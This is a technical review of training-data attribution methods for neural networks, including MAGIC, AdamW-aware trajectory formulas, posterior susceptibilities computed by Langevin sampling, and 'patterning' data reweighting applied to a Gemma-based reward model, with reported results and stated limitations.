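*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the randomness instead of averaging over it. It fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so the final loss is a deterministic function of the weights on the training points. It then computes the exact derivative of this function and uses it to predict the loss after points are removed.

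Running the recursion forward gives the effect of one training point, or one direction Q, on every target. To get the effect of every training point on one target, the method starts with the target's gradient at the final parameters, v = g_T, and works backward through training, replacing v with (I − ηH_t)v at each step. A training point's contribution at each step is the dot product of v with the point's gradient, scaled by the learning rate and the point's share of the batch.

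The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, and storing them all would take too much space. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose demonstrations for training robots, describes how an algorithm called REPLAY avoids this. REPLAY saves the model only occasionally and repeats the training steps in between whenever it needs an intermediate state.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training data and retrained with the same random choices. They evaluated their method by the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, averaged over test examples. Their method scored 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

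An exact derivative predicts the effect of removing training examples only if the final loss changes smoothly with the weights on those examples. Many standard training procedures lack this smoothness, but small changes often make them smooth. The prediction also applies to only one training run, so to estimate the average effect over runs, an analyst has to repeat the calculation with several random seeds and average the results.

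MAGIC requires a separate backward pass for each test example, but a single pass is enough for the expected loss over a whole test set, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same linearity to estimate the effects on many individual test examples from fewer passes. Each backward pass differentiates a weighted combination of test losses, and an additional forward pass measures how much each test example has in common with that combination. The best combinations for reconstructing the influence scores prioritize test examples with large influences, while those for predicting the results of retraining equally well on every test example treat all test examples as equally important. On an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model, each of the two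 methods outperformed the alternatives at its intended task.

### Errors that build up over training

Many trajectory methods use the formula for plain stochastic gradient descent even if a different optimizer trained the model. Most language models use AdamW, which averages recent gradients and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradients. Removing an example therefore changes later steps through these running averages as well as through the parameters. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a formula that accounts for both effects. They tested both formulas by removing an example from a single training step and then completing the run. The table gives some of the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes in loss.

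| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
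| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but its accuracy still fell sharply at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. A higher learning rate makes the error at each step larger, and a longer run accumulates more of these errors. Rounding errors and other hardware effects were relatively small. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. In four tests, the rank correlation between the estimated and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89.

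They then used the scores to choose data during training. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. For a small network, the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

Their study did not test MAGIC, but *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, November 2026) did, using language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, the backward pass failed numerically. The vector v grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over 30,518 steps. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent numbers above about 10³⁸, and 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of v made all the scores finite, but they were inaccurate, with linear datamodeling scores of only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs.

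Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. For a larger model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues started from each of four checkpoints and attributed only the next 100 steps. The score was 0.86 in one window and at least 0.99 in the other three. A dot product of gradients at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with retraining. With the smaller model, a window of 400 steps gave a score of −0.08, although the batches in that test were also smaller.

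The accurate scores were specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the rank correlation between the scores of the same blocks of text was at most 0.09. Suppose each score is the sum of a part common to all runs and an independent part for each run. If the correlation between runs is 0.05, the common part accounts for 5% of the variance, and raising that share to half requires averaging the scores over 19 runs.

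Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. Across runs, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data as a whole, and similarly overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. Their average scores were close to zero, but removing them still reduced the model's performance. When retrained without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same number of random blocks were removed instead. It solved 126 when retrained without the arithmetic facts. The worked examples used the same format as the test problems, so some of their effect may come from the format rather than the arithmetic.

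### Replacing training runs with a posterior

A posterior distribution gives a different model of the randomness. It assigns the parameters a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL(θ, P)) φ(θ),

where φ is a prior distribution, n is the number of data points and β is the inverse temperature. A larger β concentrates the probability on parameters with low loss. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and P is the empirical distribution, β = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

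Let f(θ) be any quantity of interest, such as the loss on a target, and write ⟨f⟩ for its average over the posterior. On the mixture path the loss becomes L(θ, P) + εΔL(θ), where ΔL(θ) = L(θ, Q) − L(θ, P). The average is therefore

⟨f⟩_ε = ∫ f exp(−nβ(L + εΔL)) φ dθ / ∫ exp(−nβ(L + εΔL)) φ dθ.

Differentiating the numerator at ε = 0 contributes −nβ⟨fΔL⟩, and differentiating the denominator contributes +nβ⟨f⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Together they give

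d⟨f⟩/dε = −nβ[⟨fΔL⟩ − ⟨f⟩⟨ΔL⟩] = −nβ Cov(f, ΔL).

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) divides this derivative by nβ and calls the result, −Cov(f, ΔL), the susceptibility, after the physical quantity that measures how a material responds to a field. Moving the data toward Q makes parameters with a low loss on Q more probable, so if f also tends to be low at those parameters, its average falls. Calculating the susceptibility requires only the original posterior, not a Hessian or a unique minimum.

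At a regular minimum, the formula agrees with the one for retraining. For large nβ, the posterior is approximately normal around θ(P), with covariance matrix (nβH)⁻¹. Let δ be the displacement from θ(P). To first order, the loss on T changes by g_T′δ and ΔL changes by g_Q′δ, because the gradient on P is zero. Their covariance is g_T′(nβH)⁻¹g_Q, so

d⟨L(θ, T)⟩/dε ≈ −nβ g_T′(nβH)⁻¹g_Q = −g_T′H⁻¹g_Q.

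The factors of nβ cancel. In the mean-estimation example, where the target has mean 1 and the value 3 gets extra weight, ΔL is 4 − 3θ and the posterior variance is 1/(nβ). The covariance formula gives exactly −3, the same value found earlier by differentiating the minimum.

The two approaches differ at a flat minimum. If the loss is θ⁴/4 on P and −θ on Q, the minimizer moves at an infinite initial rate. The posterior has a variance of about 0.68/√(nβ), so its average moves at the finite rate 0.68√(nβ), which is 68 for nβ = 10,000. The linear prediction is then reliable only for ε well below 0.001, because larger changes move the average by more than the width of the posterior.

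### Sampling near a trained network

A posterior over all the parameters of a large network is too complicated to sample. Baker and colleagues instead sample near one trained network θ*, using a posterior proportional to

exp(−nβL(θ, P) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²).

The constant γ determines how strongly the samples stay near θ*. In the normal approximation the covariance matrix becomes (nβH + γI)⁻¹, and the response is

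−g_T′(H + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹g_Q.

This is the damped influence estimate used for neural networks, with damping γ/(nβ). For example, if nβ = 1,000 and γ = 10, the damping is 0.01. Temperature and localization therefore affect the estimate even when sampling is perfect.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent:

θ ← θ − (s/2)[nβ∇L(θ, batch) + γ(θ − θ*)] + √s × noise.

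Here s is the step size, and each coordinate of the noise is an independent standard normal variable. The program records f and the loss on each data point of interest at every sampled θ, then computes the covariance of f with each loss. Because covariance is linear, the susceptibility toward a distribution Q is the average of the susceptibilities toward its individual points, so the same samples can be used for every Q.

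Sampling avoids inverting a matrix but requires measuring small covariances. With 10,000 independent samples, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.01, so a true correlation of 0.01 would be hard to detect. Successive Langevin samples resemble one another, which makes the error larger. Baker and colleagues average over several independent chains, but they say this only partly solves the problem and that the effect of the sampler's settings is still poorly understood.

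### What the measurements found

Baker and colleagues studied a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text. For each head, they let only that head's parameters vary, took the model's loss as f, and measured how f responds to extra weight on individual tokens in context.

A pattern common to all the heads reflected the division of text into words and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated five heads from the rest. Earlier work had identified these five heads as the induction circuit, which predicts that a pair of tokens will recur if it appeared earlier in the text. The same separation occurred in all four independently trained models.

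Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used data with a physical parameter in place of a mixture. Each training example was a 16 by 16 grid with a connected path of occupied squares from bottom to top. The parameter h was the probability that a square was occupied before the researchers discarded the grids without a path. For a small change in h, ΔL is the covariance between the number of occupied squares and the loss, divided by h(1 − h).

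The susceptibility of the whole loss mostly showed whether the model had learned the right density of occupied squares, so Hitchcock and colleagues isolated the contribution of squares that had to be occupied for a path to exist. That contribution suggested that sparser grids would teach the model more about paths. They then retrained the model on data weighted toward either sparse or dense grids, and it was faster at learning to generate paths when the data favored sparse ones. The loss, the size of its gradient and a dot product of gradients did not predict this difference as clearly.

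In a second experiment, a network predicted the motion of colliding particles. Extra weight on states with strong collisions would have raised the loss averaged over variations in the attention heads early in training, but lowered it later. This effect changed sign just as the network's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no such change. Hitchcock and colleagues chose the sampler's settings by separately checking its stability, but did not test systematically how much the results depended on those settings.

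### Choosing data to produce a response

Instead of predicting the response to a given change in the data, an analyst can look for the change that produces a desired response. Let χ be a matrix with one row for each quantity of interest and one column for each data point, containing the susceptibilities. To first order, a change dh in the weights changes the averages by dμ = χdh, apart from the factor nβ. The smallest change that achieves a desired dμ is

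dh = χ⁺dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. If no reweighting achieves dμ exactly, this gives the closest possible response. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, introduced this method, which they call patterning.

They first tried to control the induction circuit in the small language model. They identified the tokens most closely associated with it, multiplied their weight in the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each setting. Setting the weight to 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Extra weight made the heads form earlier, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two.

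A second experiment used two rules for classifying strings of brackets. One rule accepts correctly nested strings, and the other accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data contained no strings where the rules disagree, so a model could learn either one. On strings where the rules do disagree, the original models had an average accuracy of 0.31, where 1 means a model follows the nesting rule and 0 means it follows the counting rule.

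Wang and Murfet looked for data that would reduce the posterior's weight on the nesting rule. Among solutions with equal loss, the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower local learning coefficient, estimated by nβ[⟨L⟩ − L(θ*)]. This coefficient is half the number of parameters at a regular minimum, and smaller where many directions are flat. Using susceptibilities, they identified strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding such strings raised the coefficient for the nesting rule, as predicted, and 100 retrained models had an average accuracy of 0.004.

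Adding a different set of strings, with nearly equal numbers of brackets, raised the average accuracy to 0.50, also in the desired direction, though not through the intended mechanism. These strings were meant to raise the coefficient for the counting rule, but they lowered it for both rules, and much more for the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation.

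In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model, which scores responses so that the scores can be used to train language models. Reward models often give higher scores to long, heavily formatted responses. Theirs was based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. They measured how each pair affects the loss on three parts of a benchmark called RM-Bench. In the Easy part, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In the Normal part the two match in style, and in the Hard part the wrong response is the longer or more heavily formatted one.

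Their main target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. For a second target, they treated five types of question separately, which gave 15 losses. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Test | Original weights | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
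| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the three-loss target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points, mostly because it rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on ordinary chat questions. It hardly changed on programming questions. The largest side effect was a 44.1-point fall in Easy accuracy on requests that a model should answer even though they touch on safety. The weights suggested that the cause was a small group of training pairs whose worse response was a short refusal, and changing how these pairs were treated confirmed that they accounted for most of the fall.

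The method did more than penalize length. Reweighting the pairs by length alone made Hard accuracy higher than Easy accuracy and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more. The weights also worked without recalculation for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and they partly worked for a Llama model. But Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets, so neither test was fully independent.

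The change in the data was also large. For the three-loss target, the weights had a standard deviation of 0.56, and about 5% were negative. Wang and colleagues swapped the better and worse responses in pairs with negative weights, which is not equivalent to giving the losses on those pairs a negative weight. They tuned the strength of the reweighting by experiment because they could not rely on the linear approximation.

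### Local posteriors and actual retraining

The covariance formula is exact for the posterior, but stochastic gradient descent may not produce networks with the posterior's probabilities. Wang and Murfet describe this correspondence as a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. Sampling near one trained network adds a further assumption, because retraining may lead to a different solution. If training reaches solution k with probability p_k, and ⟨f⟩_k is the average of f near that solution, then

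d⟨f⟩/dε = Σ p_k d⟨f⟩_k/dε + Σ ⟨f⟩_k dp_k/dε.

Local sampling estimates the derivatives in the first sum. The second sum is the effect of training reaching some solutions more often and others less often, and it can be much larger than the first.

The capped loss with half the data at −3 and half at 3 is an extreme case. For large nβ, the average parameter in the local posterior around either fit does not respond to extra weight at 3. In the full posterior, the extra weight shifts probability toward the fit at 3, and the average parameter moves at a rate of about 0.75nβ. Gradient descent with small steps agrees with the local posterior. A run that starts within a distance of 1 from −3 ends at −3 whatever the weights are, so the average final parameter over random starting points near the two fits does not move.

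The probabilities changed in the bracket experiment. Some of the original models followed the nesting rule, but all 100 models retrained after the first change in the data followed the counting rule. Local responses at a single network could not have predicted this. Wang and Murfet sampled near models that followed each rule and used the theory of the full posterior to predict which rule would become more common. Their prediction was correct, but it gave only the direction of the change. For the second set of strings, the measured coefficients contradicted the reasoning behind the prediction.

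Sampling near several independently trained networks would show how much the local responses vary between runs. Estimating the second sum still requires either a theory of which solutions training reaches or enough retrained networks to count how often it reaches each one. For a solution that 31% of runs reach, the standard error of the estimated share is 4.6 percentage points with 100 runs, so detecting the effect of a small change in the data would require many more runs.
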